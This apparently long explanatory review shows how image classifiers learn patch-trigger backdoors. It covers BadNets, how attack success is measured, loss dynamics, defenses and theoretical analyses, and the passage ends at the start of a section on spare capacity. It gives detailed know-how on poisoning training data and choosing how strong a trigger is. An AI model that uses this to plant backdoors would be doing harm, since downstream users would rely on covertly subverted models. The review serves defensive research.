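# How image classifiers learn and internally encode stamped patch triggers

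## What a stamped patch trigger is and how its effect is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labeled training images. A backdoor attack uses the same process to teach the classifier a second, hidden rule. The classifier then works normally on ordinary pictures but outputs a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, whenever a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The simplest kind is a patch trigger, a small fixed pattern of pixels stamped on the image. Researchers have studied patch triggers since 2017. They have reported that networks usually learn the patch much faster than their main task, the classification of unstamped images, and that a small number of units inside the network respond strongly to it. Defenders now build on both findings.

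CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplanes, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. An attacker could pick 5,000 of these, stamp a small black-and-white pattern in a corner of each, and change every label to "airplane", even when the picture shows a frog. Airplane would then be the target class, each altered picture would be a poisoned image, and the poisoning rate (the share of training images that are poisoned) would be 10%. About half of the images labelled "airplane" would carry the pattern, and no image with any other label would.

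Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran this attack while testing a defense in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Their network assigned 100% of stamped test images to the target class and classified 85.43% of unstamped test images correctly, compared with 89.12% for a network trained on clean data. When they cut the poisoning rate to 1%, or 500 images, the attack still worked on 99.52% of stamped images. Accuracy on unstamped images rose only to 85.56%, so the number of wrong labels probably does not explain the gap between the poisoned and clean networks.

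### The BadNets experiments

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017), testing it first on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. That corner is dark in every clean image, so a clean digit could not set off the trigger. They repeated the attack for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. In the worst case, the error on clean digits was 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained only on clean images, and the attacked network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of stamped digits.

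They also tested a detector that sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. When the sticker was a yellow square, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the trigger. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

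In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a customer pays someone else to train the network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on validation images the trainer has never had. Because none of those images carries the trigger, the test doesn't show what the network does when the trigger appears, however many images the customer uses.

The only hint left is a small loss of accuracy on clean images, and it is a weak hint. In the CIFAR-10 case the loss was 3.7 points, but the customer would need an honestly trained twin of the same network to notice it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports 93.65% accuracy for a clean CIFAR-10 network of another design. Two honestly trained networks can therefore differ more in accuracy than a backdoored network and its clean twin. Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss in one class. With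 a picture of a bomb as the sticker, the traffic-sign network lost 2.9 points on average, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class might have become suspicious, but would have learned nothing about stickers.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unstamped test images. For the attack success rate, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give a precise definition: take the test images whose true class is not the target class, stamp them, and count the share that the network assigns to the target class. In symbols,

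attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the network, T the operation that stamps an image x, y the true class of x and t the target class.

The condition y ≠ t matters because it excludes images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them airplanes. If airplane were the target and those images counted, a perfect classifier that ignored the patch would have an attack success rate of 10% with no backdoor. Not every paper states the condition. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the rate as the fraction of stamped test images that the network classifies as the target. For an attack meant to cause any wrong answer, it uses one minus the ratio of stamped accuracy to clean accuracy. Low rates from different papers therefore may not be directly comparable.

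Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. If the attacker's target class is "airplane", a network that gives that answer for every image has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is 10%, which makes it too inaccurate to use. A network that always answers "frog" is just as useless, even though its attack success rate is zero. This matters when judging defenses, because a defender can always remove a backdoor by ruining the network. Milder versions of this happen in practice. In one of the repairs that Li and colleagues tried, retraining only the last part of the network lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 22.33%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.43% to 77.65%.

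Wu and colleagues add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of stamped images that the network assigns to their true class. It can be used to detect when a repaired network no longer classifies the stamped frog as an airplane but misclassifies it as a deer. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate and robust accuracy usually add up to nearly 100% after a defense, so most stamped images that are no longer assigned to the target class are classified correctly. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, the sum is often well below 100%.

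Poisoning rates can be hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, which turns the 10% of the CIFAR-10 example into 11.1%. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and kept the originals, so a nominal 10% makes up only 9.1% of the enlarged training set. These differences hardly matter at low rates, but when half the training set is poisoned, the ratio of poisoned to clean images is 100%.

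### Loss, gradients and channels

The two regularities concern what happens during training and what happens inside the network, so some vocabulary is necessary.

For every image, a classifier outputs a probability for each class. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the labelled class. If p is 0.1, as with blind guessing among ten classes, the loss is 2.30. At p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over the training images.

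The label in this formula is the one in the data set, even if it is wrong. A stamped frog labeled "airplane" has a low loss when the network classifies it as an airplane. An image's loss therefore depends on the network used to compute it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned images tended to have high loss because their labels clearly differed from what the clean classifier predicted, and about 20 of them were among the 300 images that the researchers inspected. When a network trains on the poisoned images, their loss instead drops quickly, and defenses that look for low loss rely on this drop.

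Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers in its calculations. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, the computer draws a small random batch of images, computes the gradient of their loss and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Images with a high loss generally affect the weights more than images the network already gets right. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and Li and colleagues trained their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the step to raise the loss, and a defender can use it to make a network lose something it has learned.

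Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The computer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixel values under it by the filter's weights and adds the products. The sums from one filter, arranged by position, form an output map called a channel. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, the first layer has 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights, which turn an image of 28 by 28 pixels into 16 channels of 24 by 24 numbers. The next convolutional layer has 32 filters.

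The numbers in a channel are its activations. They normally pass through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a channel can be at zero for most images and well above zero for a few. Liu and colleagues call a unit "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when it equals zero. They also use "pruning a neuron" to mean removing one whole channel, as does much of the pruning literature. Removing channels is a plausible defense because some units respond only when the trigger is present, as Gu and colleagues had already noticed in their traffic-sign network.

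### What the attacker controls

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack by an insider who only adds a few images to a company's training set, without knowing the network's design or the rest of the data. In the paper's face-recognition experiments, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

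The attacker in *BadNets* has far more power. He is the contractor who trains the network, and he may change the training settings or even write the final weights by hand. Gu and colleagues mostly didn't need these powers, though in some of the digit experiments they adjusted the step size and batch size to get training to converge. The attack works through the poisoned data, so Wu and colleagues classify BadNets as data poisoning, as do Dunnett and colleagues.

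Defenses differ in which of these attackers they work against. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker only plants images and the defender trains the network, so the defender can track each image's loss from the first epoch. Nguyen and Tran (2021) set training-time defenses aside in *WaNet* because their attacker delivers a trained model, which leaves the defender no training run to track. The defender can still prune, since pruning requires only the network and some clean images, but the attacker may have controlled training and been able to influence which channels carry the trigger. Liu and colleagues deliberately assumed this stronger attacker. They reasoned that assuming a weak attacker is right for showing that an attack is dangerous, but that a defense should hold against a powerful one.

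Tables of results can obscure this distinction. For instance, Li and colleagues also tested their defense on an attack whose inventors had trained the trigger and the classifier together. Li's group instead used the ready-made trigger generator to poison a data set, then trained a classifier on it in the ordinary way. Their figures for that attack therefore apply to an attacker who can only alter data.

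### Other triggers used for comparison

A corner patch is easy to see. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from clean ones, the testers misjudged 7.4% of images in the patch test and 28.0% in the test of Nguyen and Tran's own, less visible trigger. A defense may also work only because the trigger is a patch. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) criticizes both attack and defense research for relying heavily on fixed triggers that work on every image. Experiments therefore usually compare the patch with some of the following.

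- **Blended images:** Chen and colleagues lay a second picture, made partly transparent, over the original.
- **Image warping:** Nguyen and Tran bend every poisoned image slightly with the same smooth distortion, which moves existing pixels around and adds no new content.
- **Input-specific patterns:** each image receives a trigger of its own, either a patch that fails on other images, as in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, or a pattern invisible to people, as in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020).
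- **Clean-label poisoning:** the attacker stamps only images whose labels are already correct, in contrast to the "dirty-label" attacks, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) terms them, that pair stamped images with a label of the attacker's choice; Turner and colleagues first distort the images so that they are hard to classify without the trigger.

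## How quickly networks learn the trigger compared with the main task

Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16-1, a narrow convolutional network with 16 layers, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned and no defense. They tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images separately for nine attacks, including the BadNets patch. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs. In six, including BadNets, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two of the 100 epochs.

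Among the three slower attacks, SIG lays a wave pattern over the whole image, while FC and LBA use triggers computed by optimization. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, where "stronger" means a higher attack success rate. In their results, the six fast attacks did end with higher success rates (99.76% to 100%) than the three slow ones (99.46%, 99.13% and 88.52%). But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because all the rates except the last lie within one percentage point of each other and the nine attacks differ in much besides strength.

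The training conditions also favoured the attacker. Most people who train image classifiers randomly shift, mirror or partly cover the training images so that the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice. Li and colleagues trained the backdoored networks without this data augmentation because it can weaken the trigger, so every poisoned image showed the complete patch in the same place in every epoch.

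They drew the same curves for two other datasets, again at a 10% poisoning rate but with only three attacks (BadNets, Trojan and Blend). They offer these curves as further examples of fast learning and don't discuss them individually. One dataset was GTSRB, about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The other was a subset of ImageNet with 12,406 photographs in 12 classes, on which they trained a deeper network, ResNet-34. The ImageNet photographs are 224 by 224 pixels, so the comparison extends beyond tiny images.

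### What an average loss hides

The average loss on poisoned images can look like zero on a plot of this kind while some of the images still have a high loss. If 4,900 of the 5,000 poisoned images have a loss of 0.001 and the other 100 have a loss of 2.30, the value for blind guessing among ten classes, the average is only 0.047. A defender who removed every image with a low loss would leave those 100 in the training set. Li and colleagues point out that this can be enough for an attack to work, since two of their nine attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

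The clean curve also hides variation, because a network learns some clean images almost at once. If 4,500 of the 45,000 clean images had a loss of 0.01 and the average over all 45,000 were still 1.0, the two curves would be far apart, but those 4,500 images would have losses similar to those of the poisoned images. The overlap grows during training because the network keeps learning the clean images after it has learned the patch. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, only 26% of them were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

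The loss curves support the claim that the network learns poisoned images, as a group, faster than clean ones during a short period, but not that it learns every poisoned image before every clean one. A defense that sorts individual images needs something closer to the stronger claim.

### The effect of the poisoning rate

Li and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. Wu and colleagues later found the same across several attacks, and that a more conspicuous trigger also speeds up learning. They also report that the gap between poisoned and clean loss early in training is larger at high poisoning rates than at low ones.

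Part of this effect comes from the number of stamped images the network processes in each epoch. A network trained at 1% needs 20 epochs to process the 10,000 stamped images that a network trained at 10% processes in two. A random batch of 256 images contains about 26 stamped images at 10% and two or three at 1%. The loss would therefore fall faster per epoch at 10% even if each stamped image reduced it equally at both rates. To find out whether each image also has a larger effect at 10%, one would have to plot the loss against the number of stamped images processed.

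A low poisoning rate helps an attacker because it makes the poisoned images harder to pick out by their loss, and the BadNets patch works almost as well at 1% as at 10%.

### Gradients, forgetting and an exception

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and varied the attack, the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. In most settings, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, as in the earlier experiments.

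They also recorded three other quantities in every epoch. One was the number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies a training image according to its label in one epoch and gets it wrong in the next. The second was the size of the average gradient, computed separately for poisoned and clean images. The third was the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the images agree about a weight. For a single weight it is usually

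signal-to-noise ratio = (mean of the gradient over the images)² / (variance of the gradient over the images),

and Wu and colleagues averaged the ratio over the weights of the network. If the gradients of one weight on four images are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, all four images push the weight in the same direction by about the same amount, and the ratio is 50. If they are 3, −2, 1 and −1, the pushes mostly cancel and the ratio is about 0.02.

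The poisoned images had a much larger average gradient than the clean ones, and their signal-to-noise ratio stayed higher for a long period. Once the network had learned a poisoned image, it rarely forgot it. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the poisoned images are uniform in some way, which is plausible because they all carry the same label and, in the BadNets case, the same patch. But with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger, the gradient and the ratio for poisoned images became smaller. They explain this by suggesting that the network learns such triggers so easily that little is left to correct. The size of the gradient on a group of images therefore isn't a simple measure of how fast the network is learning them, because the gradient shrinks once the loss is low.

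The patch trigger is the exception in this study. In some of the BadNets settings, the loss on poisoned training images was not below the loss on clean ones, even though the attack had clearly worked, with a success rate on test images much higher than the clean accuracy. How can a network respond reliably to a patch on new images when it seems to do badly on the images it learned the patch from?

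Wu and colleagues suspect that the BadNets patch is so small that random transformations of the training images sometimes cut it off. They report no test of this, but the possible effect can be calculated for a common form of augmentation, which Li and colleagues used when they compared defenses. It adds a border of four pixels to each side of the image and then cuts out a random window of the original size. A CIFAR-10 image has 81 possible windows. If a 3-by-3-pixel patch sits right in the corner, 25 of the windows keep all of it, 24 keep part of it and 32 lose it completely.

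In about 40% of cases, the network would receive an ordinary picture of a frog labelled "airplane". A good classifier will have a high loss on such a picture. If it gives "airplane" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and the average over all poisoned images is at least 1.8 even if the loss on the others is zero. Test images are not cropped in this way, so their patches are always whole and the attack success rate can be close to 100%. Cropping could therefore explain the whole mismatch between the high training loss on poisoned images and the high attack success rate, even if the network is not slow to learn the patch.

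Another result in the same study hints that the training images were mirrored. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right corner, but not to patches in the two bottom corners. Random mirroring would have this effect because it moves the patch from left to right. However, the pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, so this is weak evidence.

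Other factors can also produce such a mismatch. Loss has no upper limit, so a few stamped images on which the network is confidently wrong can raise the average a lot, even if it assigns nearly all the others to the target class. The comparison also mixes training and test images. A network can partly memorize its clean training images, which brings their loss close to zero, and still misclassify many clean test images. By the end of training, a poisoned loss that is "not lower" than the clean loss may therefore not be very high. Computing the loss on the same poisoned training images without cropping them takes little compute and could separate these explanations. If the loss falls sharply, the network had already learned the patch.

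Whichever explanation is right, the exception matters to a defender who sorts images by the loss recorded during training. When augmentation crops the patch out of a poisoned image, the image has a high loss and looks like a hard clean image.

### An earlier observation in the opposite direction

Three years before the experiments of Li and colleagues, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) reported in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* that networks learn poisoned images later than clean ones. They tracked the share of good and bad training images that a network classified according to their labels after each epoch, in four settings. In two, the bad data were CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels. In the third, they were pictures from a second dataset mixed into the training set of an image generator. The fourth was a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with 250 stamped images.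 In all four settings, the network was more accurate on the good data early in training.

Shen and Sanghavi built a defense on this observation, and its success is further evidence for it. The procedure trains a network, ranks the training images by their loss, keeps those with the lowest loss and retrains from scratch on them. In the backdoor tests it kept 98% of the images, setting aside about 1,000 in each round, and ran for four short rounds and one full round. In four attacks that used a small X or L as the trigger, the attack success rate was between 96.3% and 98.1% with ordinary training and between 0.1% and 1.3% with the procedure. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

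Shen and Sanghavi's procedure, which discards the images with the highest loss after short rounds of training, could only work if most of the poisoned images were among them. On the 10% BadNets data of Li and colleagues, where the poisoned loss is almost zero after two epochs, it would presumably discard difficult clean images and keep the stamped ones. Shen and Sanghavi report that the procedure performed poorly without early stopping. By the end of a full training run the network has learned the stamped images too, as the success rates above 96% show.

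The paper also contains proofs that the procedure converges, but only for models much simpler than deep networks. The proofs assume that the bad examples have wrong outputs but unaltered inputs, which rules out stamped images.

Li and colleagues mention the disagreement in a single sentence. They reply that the earlier work tested only simple BadNets attacks and that more diverse attacks would be interesting to study. This reply is weak because their own BadNets run was among the fastest of the nine, so the choice of a simple patch can't explain why Shen and Sanghavi found the opposite.

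The number of poisoned images is a more likely explanation. Shen and Sanghavi replaced 5% of one class with stamped images, which amounts to 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set. Li and colleagues used 5,000 (10%) in their main experiment and 500 in their run at the lowest rate. At 250 per epoch, the network needs 40 epochs to process as many stamped images as it did in the first two epochs of the 10% run. Until it learns the trigger, the network treats a stamped frog labelled "airplane" mostly as a frog with the wrong label, and Shen and Sanghavi's other experiments suggest that networks are slow to fit wrong labels.

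The two experiments differ in other ways that could contribute. One measured accuracy and the other loss, and they used different marks. In each of Shen and Sanghavi's four reported tests, the stamped images came from a single class. Their 16-layer WideResNet may also have been much wider, since they used a version with ten times as many channels in their tests with wrong labels. Changing only the number of stamped images, from 250 to 5,000, on one network would show at what point the order reverses.

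If the count is the main reason, both observations can be correct, but then it is too strong to say that a successful attack must be learned quickly. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn because the attack would otherwise fail or need a higher poisoning rate. Shen and Sanghavi's stamped images made up only 0.5% of the training set and were at first learned more slowly than the clean ones, but the attack still ended with a success rate above 96%.

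### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked training with other measurements in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16, two common convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used poisoning rates of 10% and 1% for the BadNets patch and, like Li and colleagues, no data augmentation.

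Liu and colleagues tracked mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One of their measurements relates the input image to the activations in the last hidden layer, just before the output. This measurement is useless in an ordinary network, because the activations can preserve every small difference between images, and the result then depends only on how many images there are. They therefore added random noise inside the network during training so that only larger differences in activation count.

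With the BadNets patch at a 10% poisoning rate, this number rose sharply for poisoned images early in training. At the same time, the stamped images formed a separate cluster in a two-dimensional map of the last hidden layer. The cluster later split into smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to the network learning what the stamped pictures show. Blended images also separated from clean ones early, while images with a warping trigger did so only later in training. At a 1% poisoning rate, the network's output on BadNets images became less certain than at 10%, consistent with the effect of the poisoning rate on the loss.

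These results agree with the loss curves of Li and colleagues but measure something different. A separate cluster shows that the last layer distinguishes stamped images from clean ones, but not that the network already assigns the stamped images to the target class. Liu and colleagues don't report loss or accuracy by epoch, which would show whether it does. Their networks also differ from normally trained ones because of the added noise. Liu and colleagues criticize the earlier study for not considering different types of attack, which is hard to understand, given that it compared nine.

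There is even less evidence for vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and compute how the tiles relate to one another. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defenses developed for convolutional networks perform much worse on these models. This could be because transformers learn the patch more slowly, or because they learn it just as fast but store it differently. Wu and colleagues included a vision transformer in their large comparison of attacks and defenses, but they analyzed learning speed only on the 18-layer convolutional network. A limited search found no loss curves from 2025 or 2026 for patch triggers on vision transformers, though some may exist.

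The effect of data augmentation is the more pressing gap, because augmentation is part of ordinary training. The experiments in which networks learn the patch fastest don't use it, and the one study that attributes its exceptional result to random transformations did not repeat the run without them. Comparing two otherwise identical runs on CIFAR-10, one with random cropping and one without, would take little compute.

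## Why a stamped patch is easy to learn

Research on shortcuts offers one explanation for why networks learn patches quickly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on ordinary tests but fail when conditions change. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognizing the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from other hospitals. They also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer indicated the class.

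The network learned position even though shape would have predicted the training labels just as well. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method all influence which features a network learns easily. Cross-entropy, for example, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and stochastic gradient descent tends towards simple functions. A convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using the position shortcut. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the network. Calling a patch easy because networks learn it quickly would be circular, so an explanation needs properties that the patch has before training starts.

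A patch is a shortcut in the sense that it predicts the label without the features that define the class. It differs from the hospital token, which was an easier way to predict a label that the network could also have predicted from the lungs. When a stamped frog is labelled "airplane", nothing about the frog suggests an airplane, so the network must either use the patch or memorize the individual picture. Clean-label attacks are more like the hospital case, because the network can recognize a stamped airplane from the airplane itself unless the attacker distorts the image first, as Turner and colleagues did.

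Some shortcuts also keep a network from learning its main task. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes training images altered with specially computed noise, which lead a network to do very badly on ordinary test images. With a stamped patch at a 10% poisoning rate, the network learns the patch rule, but it must also learn to recognize frogs and trucks to lower its loss on the 90% of images without a patch.

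### Three properties of the patch

Frogs differ in colour, posture and background, but the stamped pixels are the same in every image. Each stamped image should therefore push the same weights in a similar direction, which would explain the agreement between gradients that Wu and colleagues measured. But constancy can't be the whole explanation, because the wave pattern in the SIG attack is also fixed, and Li and colleagues' network learned it more slowly than the corner patch.

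In the training set, the patch also appears with only one label, "airplane". A green background, by contrast, can appear behind a frog, a deer or a horse, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

Finally, a single small filter can detect the patch, whereas recognizing a frog takes many filters over several layers. Suppose the patch is a 3-by-3 checkerboard with five white pixels (value 1) and four black ones (value 0). A filter with weight +1 at the white positions and −1 at the black ones outputs 5 on the patch. On a uniform area, or on a straight horizontal or vertical edge, it outputs at most 1. If the network then subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, the result is 2 on the patch and 0 in those other places.

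Such a filter would detect the patch anywhere in the image. But the CIFAR-10 network of Wu and colleagues did not respond to the patch in the bottom corners, so later layers must have used its position as well. In *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) instead find that a convolutional network memorizes how the trigger changes an image's frequencies, meaning its mix of coarse and fine patterns.

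These three properties plausibly explain why networks learn patches fast, but the comparisons between attacks don't isolate any of them, because a patch, a warp and a wave differ in constancy, size and visibility at once. A direct test would change one property at a time, for example by giving 30% of the stamped images random labels, or by scattering the nine pixels across the image so that no small filter could cover them.

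### A constructed example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of stamped images and the consistency of their labels could matter. For each image, a linear classifier with ten classes receives a list of features, such as "patch present" or "green background", each set to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score of each class is a weighted sum of these features, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. All weights start at zero, so every class starts with a probability of 0.1.

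In the first step of gradient descent, the weight between a feature f and a class t rises in proportion to

E[ f (1[y = t] − p_t) ],

where E is the average over the training images, 1[y = t] equals 1 if the label is t and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the predicted probability of t. For a feature that is either present or absent, this is the share of images that have the feature, multiplied by the amount by which the share of t labels among them exceeds 0.1.

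At a 10% poisoning rate, the trigger is present in 10% of the images and all of them have the target label, so its weight grows in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose an ordinary feature is present in 30% of the images of its own class and in 5% of all others. Its own class contributes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027 and the other classes subtract 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045, which leaves 0.0225. The trigger's weight therefore grows four times as fast. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the two weights grow equally fast, even though the ordinary feature is present in three times as many images as the trigger, because only 40% of those images belong to its class.

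| Feature | Share of images that have it | Share of those with label t | Initial growth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, 10% poisoning | 10% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Trigger, 2.5% poisoning | 2.5% | 100% | 0.0225 |
| Trigger, 0.5% poisoning | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0045 |
| Ordinary feature (30% of its class, 5% of others) | 7.5% | 40% | 0.0225 |
| Distinctive feature (90% of its class, 1% of others) | 9.9% | 91% | 0.0801 |

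At 0.5%, the rate in Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor tests, the network initially learns the trigger five times more slowly than the ordinary feature. This agrees with their finding that the network learned the stamped images later than the clean ones. But the 2.5% crossover comes from the invented numbers. If each class had a feature as distinctive as the one in the last row, the trigger would be only slightly ahead even at 10%.

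The strength of the trigger also matters. If the trigger feature has the value a instead of 1, its weight grows a times as fast, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by a to compute the score (the logit). The trigger's contribution to the score of the target class therefore initially grows at

a² × 0.9 × poisoning rate.

Doubling the amplitude quadruples this speed, from 0.09 to 0.36 at a 10% poisoning rate. At the doubled amplitude, the classifier would learn the trigger as fast as the ordinary feature at a poisoning rate of only 0.625%.

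The linear model is given "patch present" as a ready-made feature, whereas a real network has to learn the filter that detects the patch. The formula also covers only the first step, and growth slows after that as the predicted probability of the target class rises. Real images have many ordinary features whose effects add up. An image with four features like the one in the example gains as much on its own class in the first step as a stamped image gains on the target class. Poisoning also makes the target label more common. If the attacker picks the 10% at random, 19% of all labels are "airplane", and a constant term in the airplane score would initially grow by 0.09 too, raising that score for every image, stamped or not.

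### A proof for a small convolutional network

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyze a network that learns its own filters. Each artificial image consists of separate tiles, and each tile is a list of numbers. One tile contains one of K features that indicate which of two classes the image belongs to, another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The attacker replaces one of the weak-noise tiles with a fixed trigger and changes the label. The network applies every channel to every tile and adds up the results. Training changes only the filters in the first layer.

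Near zero, a channel's output is the cube of its filter's response to the tile (divided by 3), so filters that already respond a little improve faster than those that hardly respond. Let g be the strongest response to the trigger among all filters, n the number of training images, m the number of poisoned ones, ‖v‖ the size of the trigger and σ the typical size of the random initial weights. Early in training, leaving out constants,

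g′ ≈ (m/n) ‖v‖² g², starting from about g = σ‖v‖.

The time until g reaches a value of about 1 is therefore roughly

n / (m σ ‖v‖³).

The same calculation for a class feature of size 1 gives K/σ, because each feature appears in only n/K images. Li and Liu describe the process as a race between the trigger and the class features. With 50,000 images and 100 features, each feature appears in 500 images. A trigger of the same size would take about a tenth as long to learn as a class feature if it appeared in 5,000 images, and the same time if it appeared in 500. Doubling the trigger's size cuts the time to an eighth. The formulas describe only how the times scale in very large problems, so these figures are not predictions for CIFAR-10.

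The main theorem makes this rigorous under four assumptions. The trigger must be orthogonal to all class features, so a filter can respond to one without responding to the others. The number of dimensions per tile must be very large compared with the number of images, the poisoned images must be a vanishing share of the training set, and m‖v‖² must be much larger than n/K. Under these conditions, the network almost certainly reaches a high attack success rate first and high clean accuracy later. If the same network trains on clean data, the attack success rate stays low.

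Li and Liu also prove that once a network has learned both the trigger and the class features, it keeps responding more strongly to the trigger, so the trigger overrides the object in a stamped image. In a dirty-label attack, a stamped training image contains both the trigger and a feature of its true class, but its label matches only the trigger. If the response to the class feature became stronger, the network would misclassify the stamped training images, and the higher loss would strengthen its response to the trigger again.

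The condition on m‖v‖² comes close to assuming that the classifier learns the trigger before the class features. The class features have size 1, so the trigger has to be larger than they are or present in more images than each of them. The proof explains why the classifier learns such a trigger first, but not whether a real corner patch meets the condition, since nobody can simply count the class features in a photograph.

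Their experiments support the direction of the result. With a BadNets patch on 5% of CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs, and the average gradient on poisoned images was larger. On MNIST, they measured the time until the attack success rate stayed above 95%. With 10,000 training images, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% shortened this time from 18 to 9. The formula predicts a fivefold reduction, so the measured effect is much weaker, although the time to a 95% success rate is not quite the quantity in the formula. The formula also doesn't explain another difference in the MNIST results. The attack succeeded on 99.33% of stamped images when 200 of 10,000 training images were poisoned, but on only 68.95% when 200 of 2,000 were.

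The power to which the trigger's strength is raised depends on the model. It is a square in the linear example and a cube in this network. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a fourth power for the success of an attack on a fully trained classifier. The classifier is a single artificial neuron that can respond to the square of one feature. If the neuron stays linear, success depends on the poisoned share times the square of the trigger's strength, as in the constructed example. If the squared feature lines up with the trigger, success depends on the poisoned share times the fourth power of the strength. To get the same success with one hundredth as many poisoned images, an attacker then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear classifier.

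In a test based on the digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared feature and 15% without it. However, Seddik and Seddik sampled the data for such tests from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the images, and their trigger was a pattern along which the images already vary most, unlike a stamped corner patch. Their theory also describes only the result of training, not how learning proceeds over time. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation, though it derives limits on a backdoored model's performance for any constant trigger.

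### Spare capacity

A classifier can learn the patch as a second rule only if that rule is compatible with the main task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) give an exact condition for this in two-class problems where some available classifier makes no mistakes and the learner always finds a classifier that fits every training label.

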